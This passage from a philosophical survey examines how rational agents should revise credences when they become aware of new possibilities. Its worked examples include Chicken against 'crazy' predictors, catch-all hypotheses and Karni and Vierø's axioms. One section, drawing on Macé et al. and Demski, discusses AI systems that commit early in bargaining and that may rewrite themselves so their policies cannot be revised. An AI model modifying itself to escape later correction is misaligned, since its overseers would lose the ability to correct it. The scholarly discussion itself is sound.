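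In his example, adapted here to Jan, an agent is 90% confident in a prior that gives 1/2 to Jan's being on the left, and 10% confident in one that gives it 2/3. She uses the first, so her credence is 1/2. Then she becomes aware of the social axis, from libertarian to authoritarian, and each prior has to cover four possibilities instead of two. Reverse Bayesianism requires each prior to keep its old ratio of left to right, but many extensions do that. She takes ten extensions of the first prior seriously and only one of the second.

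| Credence that Jan is on the left | Confidence before | Number of extensions | Confidence in each extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 2/3 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |

The most probable item on her new list is the single extension of the second candidate, so her credence that Jan is on the left jumps from 1/2 to 2/3. (That extension might give 1/2 to left-libertarian and 1/6 to each of the other three possibilities. Schipper prints different numbers at this point, which put "left" at 3/4 and so break his own condition. The numbers used here come from earlier in his note, and the example works with them.) To an observer she has violated Reverse Bayesianism, although she obeyed it in extending every candidate and in redistributing her confidence. This can happen even if she has little doubt about the first candidate. If she is 99% confident in it and divides that among 100 extensions,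 each gets 0.0099, and the second candidate's single extension is still the most probable at 0.01.

The jump occurs only because she picks the most probable candidate. If she averaged the candidates instead, her credence that Jan is on the left would be 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.517, both before and after the discovery. Schipper grants that picking one candidate gives his model "a non-Bayesian flavor".

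In form, this turns Pettigrew's descriptive question into a rule, since the agent must abandon her prior exactly when an extension of some other candidate has her highest confidence. But the model doesn't specify how she should spread her confidence over the extensions. Had she put 0.5 on one extension of the first candidate and divided the other 0.4 among the rest, she would have kept her prior. By dividing her confidence in the favourite finely enough, she can make any candidate in which she had some confidence win, provided she doesn't divide that one as well. The model also gives no reason to count a prior's many possible extensions against it, and doing so resembles the mistake of counting kinds of liberal.

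The model does require that, in a refinement, her new credences in the old propositions match one of the priors she already took seriously. The filmgoer who moves from 1/2 to 0.62 would be rational only if he had previously given some weight to a prior of 0.62. Pettigrew's agent faces no such requirement. It seems too strict for a discovery that changes how someone sees a whole subject, yet Schipper hopes to cover what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences.

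### Changing one's mind for no reason at all

If no norm requires an agent to keep her credences, she may also change them when she has neither new evidence nor a new idea. Philosophers call this flip-flopping. One objection to it is based on accuracy and uses a theorem that Pettigrew himself proved with R. A. Briggs.

Suppose an agent's credence in rain tomorrow is 0.4 in the morning and 0.6 in the afternoon, and she has learned nothing in between. Her total Brier penalty for the two credences is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 if it rains and 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 if it doesn't. If she had held 0.5 throughout, the total would have been 0.50 either way. For any strictly proper measure and any two different credences, holding some credence in between at both times would have done better whatever the weather. Her pair of credences is therefore accuracy-dominated, which seems to show that flip-flopping is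 irrational.

Pettigrew accepts that it would be irrational to choose this pair at the outset. By the afternoon, however, the agent has already held 0.4 all morning, so she can no longer hold 0.5 throughout. She can only choose between keeping 0.4 and changing it.

| Credence in the morning and afternoon | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (no longer available) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
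| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Neither option is better in both cases, so she needs a credence in rain to choose between them. Staying has the lower expected penalty by the old credence of 0.4 (0.48, versus 0.52 for moving), but moving has the lower one by the new credence of 0.6 (0.52, versus 0.56 for staying). So the accuracy argument supports staying only if she already accepts 0.4 as the standard.

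This reply is convincing as far as it goes, but it also limits Pettigrew's accuracy argument for the Weak Reflection Principle. Like the objection, that argument relies on a comparison between what the agent does and a prior that she can no longer adopt once her awareness has grown. If the comparison is irrelevant in the afternoon, the principle can criticise a plan or a disposition but not the change of credence itself. The reply also doesn't help an agent who can foresee the change. In the morning, an agent who knows that she will be at 0.6 by the afternoon can still choose 0.5 for both.

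### When a bettor can profit

The same change of mind can cost the agent money, as the sure-loss theorem implies. A bettor who knows that her credence in rain will move from 0.4 to 0.6 can buy a £10 bet on rain from her for £4 in the morning and sell it back to her for £6 in the afternoon. If her credence might equally well have fallen to 0.2, he would have risked holding a bet that she valued at only £2. So he can exploit her only if he can predict which way her credence will move.

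It also matters who can make the prediction. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) discusses a thought experiment in which Beauty is woken once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and cannot remember any earlier waking. One well-known set of bets against her works only if the bookmaker knows which day it is, which she doesn't. The paper argues that a sure loss is a much better sign of irrationality when the bookmaker knows nothing that she doesn't, so that she loses even if she fully understands his strategy.

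Awareness growth adds a danger that the theorem does not cover, because a bettor may be able to choose what the agent discovers. Suppose the agent who gives equal credence to every position she can name has three positions, exactly one of which is about to divide in two. Her credence in "liberal" will rise from 1/3 to 1/2 if "liberal" divides, and fall to 1/4 if one of the others does. The average over the three cases is 1/3, her current credence, and the same holds for "centrist" and "conservative". She therefore satisfies the Weak Reflection Principle, so a bettor who has to wait and see which idea occurs to her cannot be sure of a profit.

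But suppose a bettor buys a £12 bet on "liberal" from her for £4 and then mentions that there are two kinds of liberal. She will buy the bet back for £6. Or he can sell her the bet for £4, mention that there are two kinds of conservative, and then buy it back for £3. He can profit without knowing any more about Jan than she does, as long as he knows a distinction she hasn't considered and knows that she sets her credences by counting possibilities.

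One such loss is not a serious failing, since the bettor had a concept that she lacked. A habit of losing this way is more serious, because she can discover it herself. If she knows that new labels change her credences and keeps trading with people who supply them, she understands how she is being exploited and loses anyway. She can avoid this by refusing to trade, or by keeping her old credences whenever a discovery is only a refinement. The second policy is Conservatism. Avoiding exploitation is a better practical argument for it than any of the six, but it applies only where other people can choose what she thinks of and gain from her response.

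### Chicken with an opponent nobody foresaw

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) study an opponent of this kind in *Open-minded updatelessness*. They worry about advanced AI systems that bargain with one another. In a commitment race, each side gains by committing to a tough policy before the other does, so a system may commit before it has thought of important possibilities. The systems they have in mind are updateless, meaning that each follows the policy that was best by its starting prior, even when new information makes an action under that policy look bad.

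The example is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. The other driver moves first and predicts Alice's policy perfectly. Alice's utility is 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor dares if he foresees that Alice will swerve in response, and swerves if he foresees that she will dare. Alice has thought only of normal predictors, so she adopts a policy of always daring and expects a utility of 0.

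Then the predictor dares. Alice had considered this impossible, and it now occurs to her that he may be "crazy", meaning that he dares whatever her policy is. Let p be the probability that he is crazy. If she always dares, she gets 0 against a normal predictor and −10 against a crazy one, so her expected utility is −10p. If her policy is to swerve when he dares, a normal predictor will foresee it and dare, so she gets −1 in either case. Swerving is better if p is greater than 1/10.

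| Policy once she has thought of crazy predictors | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected, p = 1/2 | Expected, p = 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep daring | 0 | −10 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps daring. Macé and colleagues prefer an open-minded agent, who replaces her prior with the one she now thinks she should have had at the start, and then follows the best available policy by that prior. This resembles Pettigrew's test, except that Alice asks what she should have believed rather than what she would have believed, and she is required to act on the answer. The proposal doesn't specify how to work out the answer. The value of 1/2 in the table comes from dividing credence equally between the two types of predictor, a division that Macé and colleagues offer only as an unrealistic illustration.

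When p is 1/2, the open-minded Alice swerves. A normal predictor can take advantage of this by deliberately daring, so that she thinks of crazy predictors and swerves. She then gets −1, where a closed-minded agent would have got 0. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an opponent does best by expanding her awareness and her new policy then does worse against him than her old one would have. They also define a cautious open-minded agent, which returns to its old policy whenever revising it would make the agent exploitable. In Chicken, the cautious agent always dares. By her own revised prior, daring has an expected utility of −5, compared with −1 for swerving. When p is above 1/10, no policy in this game is both unexploitable and optimal by the revised prior, and Macé and colleagues choose optimality.

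That choice looks right if Alice's revised prior is reasonable. Exploitation in this sense is much milder than a sure loss, because the policy that leaves her 1 worse off against a normal predictor leaves her 9 better off against a crazy one. The result is stranger when p is as low as 1/20, where the open-minded policy is to keep daring. A normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so a predictor who has dared must be crazy, and Alice drives into a certain crash. She does so because she is updateless, and being open-minded does not prevent it.

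In the forum discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, a reader who says he wrote the original post on commitment races objects that if agents revise their priors when something new occurs to them, their rivals will compete to put ideas into their heads. An agent can behave in an unexpected and bizarre way, and the others will add that type of behaviour to their priors and then give way to it. Agents would then race to surprise each other instead of racing to commit first. One reply was that opponents have an incentive to make an agent aware only of things she would have wanted to know at the start, and that she would have swerved anyway if she had been fully aware all along.

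The reply is sound for an agent who is aware of every possibility, but an opponent supplies possibilities one at a time and picks the ones that suit him. The reply also depends on her giving the new possibility a sensible credence. If only one predictor in a hundred is crazy, she would lose 0.1 on average by always daring. But if she gives every newly discovered type a credence of 1/2, she instead swerves and loses 1 each time, so normal predictors have good reason to keep daring. Another reader similarly complained that the model doesn't specify how common crazy predictors are. An agent who gave them a credence of 1/100 would go on daring, and normal predictors would gain nothing by alarming her.

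### Whether to keep an open mind

An agent who knows all this might prefer to commit herself never to revise her prior. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, argues against this for agents who follow updateless theories, of which updateless decision theory (UDT) is the best known. Such an agent's starting prior has to be broad enough for her to learn from, so it will contain a lot of nonsense. Suppose it gives probability 1/2 to her ending up in a world run by lizards, who will reward her handsomely if her policy on Earth is not an updateless one. She in fact lives on Earth, but she will keep refusing good bargains there for the sake of lizards who don't exist. Her prior gives her a reason to do this, but Demski argues that it need not be a good one.

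Demski also asks what designers should do if they want an AI system to use the human prior but have only narrowed it down to two candidates. Acting forever on a 50–50 mixture could be disastrous if one candidate is badly wrong, so the system should find out which one is right and then use it. Demski thinks people are in the same position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse. Unlike Pettigrew, Demski holds that a prior has authority as the agent's best guess at the credences she ought to have, and that she should give it up when she finds a better one. A permissivist will doubt that there is a single right prior to look for, but can accept that some priors are mistakes.

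Demski considers the objection that an agent with a strictly proper accuracy measure always expects her own credences to score best. He answers that this applies only to alternatives she can write down in full. She can believe that a better-informed friend has more accurate credences than hers without knowing what they are. She can believe the same about her own future credences, after she has had ideas that she cannot yet imagine. Her present prior can therefore give her a reason to let a more aware version of herself overrule it.

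Another objection is that an agent who departs from her starting policy has an incentive to rewrite herself so that she no longer can. Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents would choose to stay as they are either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched some basic results on when agents, including several kinds of updateless agent, preserve their own properties over time. These results weaken his reply but don't refute it, because an agent with a broad and naive prior may not meet the conditions they require.

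Macé and colleagues think that an open-minded agent would want to close her mind only if staying open takes too much computation, might lead her to beliefs or preferences that she does not now endorse, or makes other agents treat her differently. Chicken is an example of the last. If predictors can see that Alice will never reconsider, the normal ones swerve and she gets 0 instead of −1. Whether that is worth the risk of a crash depends on how likely she is to have overlooked some type of predictor, and she has to estimate this before she knows what she has overlooked.

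## Does leaving room for unknown hypotheses settle the matter?

An agent can reserve credence for hypotheses she has overlooked by adding a catch-all ("none of the above") to her agenda. Suppose she gives 0.30, 0.30 and 0.15 to three hypotheses and 0.25 to the catch-all, and then thinks of a fourth hypothesis. The new hypothesis is one way the catch-all could be true, so thinking of it splits a possibility she already considered. This makes the change a refinement of her agenda rather than an expansion, and she can take the new hypothesis's credence from the catch-all.

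| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | none | 0.25 |
| After | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Before, given that a listed hypothesis is true | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | none | 0 |
| After, given that a listed hypothesis is true | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.176 | 0.118 | 0 |

The agent has obeyed Conservatism, since every old credence is unchanged. She has also obeyed Reverse Bayesianism. On the supposition that her list is complete, as in the last two rows, the three old credences fall but stay in the ratio 2:2:1. So the two norms need not conflict when the discovery is a new rival.

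Reserving credence for unknown hypotheses lets an agent keep its old credences only if the new hypothesis warrants no more credence than the agent reserved. The man who gave 0.5 to a surprise party as soon as someone mentioned it could have kept his old credences only if he had reserved at least 0.5 for explanations he hadn't thought of.

### What credence should "none of the above" have?

A hypothesis normally gains or loses credence according to its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The catch-all has no definite likelihood, because it covers hypotheses that would make the evidence certain and others that would make it impossible.

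Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, describe a food inspector who tests a restaurant's dishes for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five dishes she tests are positive. The probability of this result is one in ten billion if the kitchen takes the precautions and 0.00032 if it doesn't. Suppose she began with a credence of 0.49 in each hypothesis and 0.02 in the catch-all. Her posterior in the catch-all then depends almost entirely on how probable five positive results are if the catch-all is true, and she has no value for that probability.

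| Probability of five positives if the catch-all is true | Posterior in the catch-all |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.11 |
| 1/32 (all sequences of five results equally likely) | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.99 |

Her posterior credence that the kitchen is dirty is almost exactly 1 minus the figure in the right-hand column, so it could be anything from 0.01 to nearly 1. Adding a catch-all has left her without a definite credence in the hypotheses she did think of.

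Another complaint, common in the literature according to de Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024), is that the probability given to the catch-all is arbitrary. Richard Bradley, for example, asks on what basis an agent could choose a probability for prospects she knows nothing about. This complaint is weaker than the one about likelihoods, because a permissivist already accepts that evidence may leave an agent free to choose between 0.30 and 0.35 for an ordinary hypothesis. The catch-all only gives her more of that freedom.

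John Earman described new theories as "shaven off" the catch-all, and he worried that the catch-all would run out. If it starts with a credence of 0.25 and each new theory takes half of what remains, the first theory gets 0.125 and the tenth gets about 0.0002. A theory should not start with a lower credence just because scientists thought of it late.

### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn keep the catch-all but do not assign it a numerical probability. In their framework, a hypothesis is a set of probability functions over the possible evidence. "Dirty kitchen" contains only the function that gives each dish an independent 20% chance of infection. The catch-all contains every function that no listed hypothesis includes.

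In the vocal version, the agent writes τ for her prior in the catch-all and x for the probability of the evidence given the catch-all, but assigns neither a value. She multiplies her priors in the listed hypotheses by 1 − τ. Her posteriors in those hypotheses then contain unknown terms, but these cancel in the ratio of any two. If the inspector began with equal credence in a dirty kitchen and a clean one, she can still work out that five positive tests make the dirty kitchen more than three million times as probable as the clean one.

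In the silent version, the agent drops the symbols and holds all her credences on the supposition that one of the listed hypotheses is true. Both versions need a second update rule, alongside conditionalization, for the arrival of a new hypothesis. If the newcomer gets credence p given the new list, then for every old hypothesis H,

c′(H given the new list) = (1 − p) × c(H given the old list).

The factor 1 − p is the same for every old hypothesis, so the ratios between their credences don't change. Keeping those ratios fixed is Reverse Bayesianism, which faces the same counterexamples as before, because a discovery can still favour one old hypothesis over another when the agent has a catch-all.

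Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend a hybrid. The agent is silent most of the time, but when a new hypothesis occurs to her, she assigns it the prior it would have had at the start and works out how well it fits the evidence she already has. Suppose that after five positive tests, the inspector wonders whether her test strips were contaminated, which would have made every test positive. If she gives the three hypotheses equal priors, contamination is now 3,125 times as probable as a dirty kitchen. Her credence in a dirty kitchen, given that one of the listed hypotheses is true, falls from nearly 1 to about 0.0003 without any new test result.

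Whether she has kept her old credences depends on which ones we mean. In the vocal version, her unconditional credence in a dirty kitchen stays the same, because the new hypothesis only replaces part of an unknown term with known ones. But nobody could have stated that credence before or after the discovery, so Conservatism about it gives her no guidance. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their norms settle what the agent should believe only on the supposition that the truth is on her list. With such credences she can price a bet that returns her stake if the list turns out to be incomplete, but she can't price an ordinary bet on a dirty kitchen or decide whether to close the restaurant.

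They also respond to Earman by leaving τ without a value. Because the probability reserved for unknown hypotheses is unspecified, and may be extremely close to 1, no one can see it running low.

### Does an open-minded agent still find the truth?

If a standard Bayesian's list of hypotheses includes the true one, then with probability 1 her predictions approach the true probabilities as evidence accumulates. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, ask whether the same holds for an open-minded agent once the true hypothesis is on her list. They focus on her predictions of the next outcome in a long series of zeros and ones.

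If only finitely many new hypotheses ever arrive, all versions of the agent have the guarantee, because after the last arrival she is a standard Bayesian with a fixed list. The guarantee can fail when false hypotheses keep arriving forever. Suppose the true probability of a 1 is always 0.9, and someone keeps proposing new hypotheses on which the next outcome is certain to be 0. The silent agent may give each new hypothesis any credence she likes, say 0.2. Even if she gives all the rest to the true hypothesis, her probability for 0 will be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28 each time, when it should be 0.1.

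Sterkenburg and de Heide show that the hybrid agent can fail too, although she seems safer because new hypotheses must share what is left in the catch-all. The trouble is that a hypothesis invented after the event can fit the past perfectly. Suppose a coin is fair and the agent gave that hypothesis a prior of 0.30. After 20 tosses, someone proposes a hypothesis on which exactly those 20 results were certain and the next toss will probably be heads. She gives it a prior of only 0.001. But the fair-coin hypothesis gave the 20 results a probability of about one in a million, so the new hypothesis ends up roughly 3,500 times as probable as the true one. Later tosses will count against it, but by then someone can propose another. If the gaps between proposals are long enough, this goes on forever, even when each new hypothesis gets half the prior of the last. This is the opposite of Earman's fear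 that late theories would get too little credence.

As a remedy, Sterkenburg and de Heide propose a forward-looking agent, who gives new hypotheses no credit for fitting old evidence. She treats each one as if it had predicted that evidence exactly as well as she did. Her credence in a new hypothesis when she adds it, given the new list, is therefore the prior she chose for it. They prove that once the true hypothesis is on her list, her predictions of the next outcome approach the true probabilities with probability 1.

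The proof requires the catch-all to have a definite prior, which all future newcomers share, so the agent cannot also use the indefinite τ to answer Earman. The theorem also assumes a procedure that determines which hypotheses arrive and what priors they get. This procedure may respond to the data, but it can affect which series of outcomes lead to convergence. The result covers only predictions of the next outcome, though Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture that the same holds for predictions about the whole future.

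The remedy seems too cautious in the case that Wenmackers and Romeijn started from, because contaminated strips are an ordinary hazard and not something the inspector invented to fit five results. After five positive tests, a forward-looking inspector who gives contaminated strips a prior of 1/3 will have a credence of 1/3 that the strips are contaminated and about 2/3 that the kitchen is dirty. She would need six more positive tests to become as confident of contamination as the hybrid inspector was at once. That caution is right for a hypothesis that someone tailored to the data, but the rule requires it for both kinds of hypothesis.

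None of this supports keeping the ratios between old credences, because the agents who fail to converge keep those ratios just as the one who converges does. Convergence depends on how much credence the new hypotheses get, which neither Conservatism nor Reverse Bayesianism determines.

### The view that all awareness growth is refinement

de Canson thinks philosophers have been wrong to treat the catch-all as defective, and that Bayesians need no new framework. An orthodox Bayesian, as she defines the position, holds that credences must be probabilistic and change by conditionalization, and that the space of possibilities as a whole represents what is necessarily true. What is necessary doesn't change when someone has an idea, so this space cannot expand.

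De Canson's example is an agent with a wrapped book who wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems and has never heard of short stories. He might realise that it could be a paperback or a hardback, which divides both of his possibilities, or that poems can be in prose or verse, which divides one of them. Philosophers already model both discoveries as refinements. De Canson holds that discovering short stories is a refinement too, because it divides the possibility that the book is neither a novel nor poems. On her view, growing awareness is always an increase in the agent's "capacity of discernment".

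If she is right, Gallow's argument and its pragmatic counterpart now require Conservatism for every discovery. They apply even when the discovery is a new rival, because a catch-all of 0.25 gives some weight to the worlds in which the rival is true. Suppose the agent gives the fourth hypothesis 0.10, as before, but takes it from the first hypothesis instead of the catch-all. Her credence in the first hypothesis drops to 0.20, and her credence that none of the original three is true rises to 0.35. By her prior, each change adds 0.01 to her expected Brier penalty, so she does worse than if she had kept her old credences.

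Leaving room for unknown hypotheses makes the arguments more general but no more convincing. Pettigrew objected that they prove too much about refinement, and anyone who agrees will now think they prove too much about every discovery. An agent whose prior has lost its authority can still ignore them. The refinement view also helps with the hard case only if the agent left some room. If she was certain that her list was complete, her credence in the catch-all was 0, and the arguments require her to give the new rival 0 as well, which is worse than no advice. She also faces the sure loss described earlier if every possible discovery would reduce that certainty.

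### Must there always be a "none of the above"?

Steele and Stefánsson deny that every agent has a catch-all. In their model, the space of possibilities grows when an agent becomes aware of more. They allow a "subjective catch-all" for an agent who expects that something new will occur to her but, as de Canson notes, they don't take it to cover everything logically possible beyond her list.

They tie possibilities to the agent's own perspective because they study beliefs through the part beliefs play in decisions. Someone who has never suspected that there is a third kind of book doesn't hedge against one. He would happily bet at very long odds that his book is a novel or poems. If we say he had some credence in "neither", we describe the possibilities we can see, not an opinion that guides what he does. Some lists also need no catch-all because they are logically exhaustive. "Jan is a liberal"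 and "Jan is not a liberal" cover every case, however many positions the agent has yet to hear of.

A defender of the refinement view can reply that the man with the book has credence 0 in "neither". But an agent who conditionalizes can never raise a credence from 0, whereas the man would readily accept that short stories exist and that his book might contain some, which suggests that his credence was not really 0. Similarly, Mahtani's guest might be only mildly surprised to find a second tenant in the flat, and that disposition looks like a small credence in "someone else". So the two sides disagree partly about what a credence is. If dispositions to react are enough, most people have a catch-all most of the time. If a credence has to be something the agent can use in deciding what to do now, many people have no credence in a catch-all until they suspect they are missing something.

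### Expecting an idea that one cannot yet state

People often suspect that there are possibilities they haven't thought of. Steele and Stefánsson observe that agents learn to recognise situations in which something new is likely to occur to them, although they can't predict what it will be. One of their examples is solar radiation management, a proposed technique for reducing climate change. Even its proponents admit that scientists cannot yet predict the consequences of using it worldwide.

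Their principle for such agents, Awareness Reflection, is related to van Fraassen's Reflection. The agent's present credence in a proposition she already entertains should equal the credence she expects to have after her awareness has grown. Suppose a minister is considering the proposition that solar radiation management would do more good than harm. She has credence 1/2 that, within a year, scientists will draw her attention to a kind of side effect that she cannot now describe. Her credence in the proposition will be 0.4 if they do and 0.8 if they don't. Her credence now should therefore be 1/2 × 0.4 + 1/2 × 0.8 = 0.6.

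Steele and Stefánsson defend the principle with an argument from bets, and the minister's case shows how such an argument can work. Suppose her credence that the technique would do more good than harm is 0.7 instead of 0.6. A bookmaker sells her, for £7, a bet that pays £10 if it would. He also sells her, for £2, a bet that pays £4 if scientists reveal a new kind of side effect within the year. Both prices are fair by her present credences. At the end of the year he buys back the first bet at what she then thinks it is worth.

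| | First bet, bought for £7 and sold back | Second bet, bought for £2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists reveal a new side effect | £4 − £7 = −£3 | £4 − £2 = +£2 | −£1 |
| They reveal none | £8 − £7 = +£1 | £0 − £2 = −£2 | −£1 |

This argument avoids two difficulties with the Weak Reflection Principle. The minister has credences to use as weights, because she can assign a credence to "something will occur to me that lowers my confidence to 0.4" without knowing what will occur to her. And the bookmaker doesn't need to know anything she doesn't.

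But the principle constrains her credence today. It takes her future responses as given and doesn't determine whether 0.4 is a reasonable response to the side effect. Like the drug-taker, she should not adjust her present credence to fit a response she expects to be an overreaction.

The minister also needs to know how much an unknown side effect would matter. Karni and Vierø, who introduced Reverse Bayesianism, address this in *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017). Their decision-maker anticipates discovering consequences that she cannot now imagine. From her choices, they derive both her probability of making such a discovery and her utility for what she would find. In a simplified example, an option has utility 10 if nothing unforeseen happens, and she is indifferent between it and a safe utility of 9. If her credence in an unforeseen consequence is 0.05, her utility for that consequence must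 be −10, because 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. If her credence is 0.10, the utility must be 0. So we can't infer her credence in the catch-all from this choice alone, but we could from a separate bet on whether anything unforeseen will happen.

An agent can also learn how much room to leave from how often she has been surprised. Schipper, in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024), studies someone who samples objects without knowing in advance what kinds there are. She can't have a credence that the next object will be of some kind she has never heard of by name, but she can have a credence that it will be new to her. Among the rules he considers is one from population genetics, which Warren Ewens published in 1972. After n objects, of which nᵢ were of kind i, the rule gives

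c(next object is of kind i) = nᵢ / (n + θ) and c(next object is of a new kind) = θ / (n + θ),

where θ is a positive number that measures how much novelty she expects.

Suppose θ is 2 and a collector has caught eight beetles on an island: four of one kind, three of another and one of a third. For the next beetle, her credences are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 in the known kinds and 0.2 in a new kind. If the next beetle is of a new kind, her credences in the three old kinds become 4/11, 3/11 and 1/11. The fourth kind gets 1/11, and the catch-all gets 2/11. The ratios between the old kinds are still 4:3:1, as Reverse Bayesianism requires, but each of the three credences has fallen.

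If she had caught another beetle of the first kind, her credence in that kind would have risen to 5/11. The average of her two possible new credences, weighted by her own predictions, is 0.4 × 5/11 + 0.6 × 4/11 = 0.4, her present credence. She satisfies Reflection, and her credence falls only because catching a beetle of some other kind is evidence.

A more general rule, due to Jim Pitman and Sandy Zabell, subtracts a fixed amount α (at least 0 and less than 1) from each known kind's count and adds it to the weight for novelty. With θ = 1 and α = 1/2, the collector's credence in a new kind is 2.5/9, or about 0.28, after her eight beetles. If the ninth is of a new kind, it rises to 3/10, whereas in Earman's picture a new theory always shrinks the catch-all. Schipper shows that this rule keeps the ratios too. But both rules apply only to beetles the collector catches. If she merely thinks of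 a fourth kind, neither rule determines what she should believe about it.

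## What changes when the discovery is a new action?

An agent can discover new actions as well as new hypotheses. The conservationist who was thinking of releasing a moth might realise that she could treat the cactus with a chemical instead. In Karni and Vierø's 2013 model, a new action refines the agent's existing possibilities by dividing them, while a new consequence adds more possibilities. The difference matters because the direct arguments for Conservatism apply only to refinement.

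### States built from actions and consequences

Karni and Vierø construct the possible states of the world from the actions the agent thinks she can perform and the consequences she thinks they could have, rather than taking the states as given. A state is a function from actions to consequences, so it specifies what would happen if she performed each action. With m actions and n consequences, there are nᵐ states.

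Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø use the example of an injured athlete who can take a painkiller or not. As far as he knows, he will be ready to compete either next month or next year. A state specifies the outcome of each action, so there are 2² = 4 states.

| | If he takes the drug | If he doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | Ready next month | Ready next month |
| State 2 | Ready next month | Ready next year |
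| State 3 | Ready next year | Ready next month |
| State 4 | Ready next year | Ready next year |

The athlete can conceive of all four states, but he believes he can't be ready next month without the drug. He therefore gives states 1 and 3 a credence of 0, and states 2 and 4 a credence of 1/2 each. Karni and Vierø call states with positive credence "feasible".

Suppose he realises that he might recover within a month without the drug. This is a new link between an action and a consequence he already knew, and it makes states 1 and 3 feasible. Karni and Vierø give the example of French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease, but not that one could lead to the other. A new link isn't awareness growth in the strict sense, because the agent could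 already conceive of every state involved. Conditionalization still can't handle it, because it never raises a credence from 0.

If the athlete instead thinks of physiotherapy, he has three actions and two consequences, which give 2³ = 8 states. Each old state divides in two. State 2, for instance, becomes one state in which physiotherapy would have him ready next month and another in which it wouldn't. If he doesn't think of physiotherapy but discovers that he might never compete again, he has two actions and three consequences, which give 3² = 9 states. The four old states remain undivided, and there are five new ones, in each of which at least one of his actions would end his career.

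### What the axioms assume

Karni and Vierø derive the agent's credences from his preferences between bets. A bet assigns each state a prize, which may be a lottery over consequences with known odds. At any one time, the agent's preferences obey the standard axioms of expected-utility theory. For example, he can rank any two bets, and improving the prize in a feasible state always makes a bet better. Further axioms connect his preferences before and after a discovery.

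One of these, invariant risk preferences, requires the agent to rank lotteries over the old consequences as he did before the discovery, provided each lottery's odds are the same in every state. Suppose the athlete could also return in six months, and he prefers a certain return then to an even chance of returning next month or next year. He must still prefer it after discovering that he might never compete again. A critic could deny this, because someone who has just realised that careers can end may come to care more about certainty.

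The axioms that most constrain the athlete's credences require consistency. When he discovers a new consequence, he must rank bets that pay the same as each other in every new state as he did when he considered only the old states. Suppose his credence is 0.1 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2, and he values prizes at their worth in pounds. He is indifferent between £12 if state 1 is true and £3 if state 2 is true, since each bet is worth £1.20. Neither bet pays anything in the new states, so he must still be indifferent after the discovery. His credence in state 2 must then still be four times his credence in state 1, as Reverse Bayesianism requires. The axiom for a new action is similar, but each bet is on the pair of states into which an old state has divided.

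In *Belief consistency and invariant risk preferences*, Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2018) proved that consistency and the expected-utility axioms already imply invariant risk preferences. For a new consequence, the argument uses two bets. One pays lottery p in every old state, the other pays lottery q, and both pay the same prize in each new state. Consistency implies that the agent ranks the bets as he ranked p and q before the discovery. The expected-utility axioms imply that he also ranks them as he ranks p and q now, so his ranking of the lotteries can't have changed. A critic who thinks that the athlete may become more cautious must therefore reject consistency or expected utility as well.

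Consistency is the easier one to reject, because it nearly restates the conclusion in terms of bets. The filmgoer was indifferent between equal bets on a thriller and a comedy, but his discovery made him prefer the bet on the thriller. Anyone who finds him reasonable will deny that preferences between old bets must stay the same after every discovery.

Economists have reached similar rules by other routes. Karni and Vierø later showed that the result holds even if the agent doesn't maximise expected utility. Dietrich (2018) developed a rival framework in which only the probabilities of events unaffected by the discovery must keep the same ratios to one another. But Steele and Stefánsson's complaint was that nobody has a general way of telling which events those are.

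Schipper (2016) raises a different problem, with the bets themselves. In state 4, neither of the athlete's actions would have him ready next month. But to derive his credences, an economist must ask him to rank bets that would have him ready next month in state 4. No action could do this, because the state specifies what every action leads to. Schipper calls such bets incoherent acts and argues that three ways of dealing with them all limit what can be inferred about beliefs from choices. The problem is more serious for economists, who define credences by choices, than for philosophers who take credences as given and could adopt the ratio rule directly.

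### How much the theorems determine

For each kind of discovery, Karni and Vierø prove that the agent's preferences obey the axioms if and only if he maximises expected utility before and after the discovery, keeps his utilities for the old consequences and follows the ratio rule. When he discovers a new consequence or a new link, the ratios between his credences in the old feasible states stay the same.

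When the discovery is a new action, each old state divides into a pair of new ones, and Karni and Vierø's rule requires the ratio between the credences in two old states to equal the ratio between the credences in their pairs. As in any refinement, keeping the ratios means keeping the credences, so each pair must have the credence that its old state had. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum derive this step explicitly in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (2021). The rule is therefore Conservatism about the old states in this case.

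The theorems don't determine how much credence the new possibilities should get. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesianism has the same gap, because conditionalization doesn't determine which prior to start with. Their reply is fair, but the gap makes the rule hard to test. Chambers and Hayashi (2018) show that the model permits arbitrary reversals of preference between available actions when the agent discovers a new consequence.

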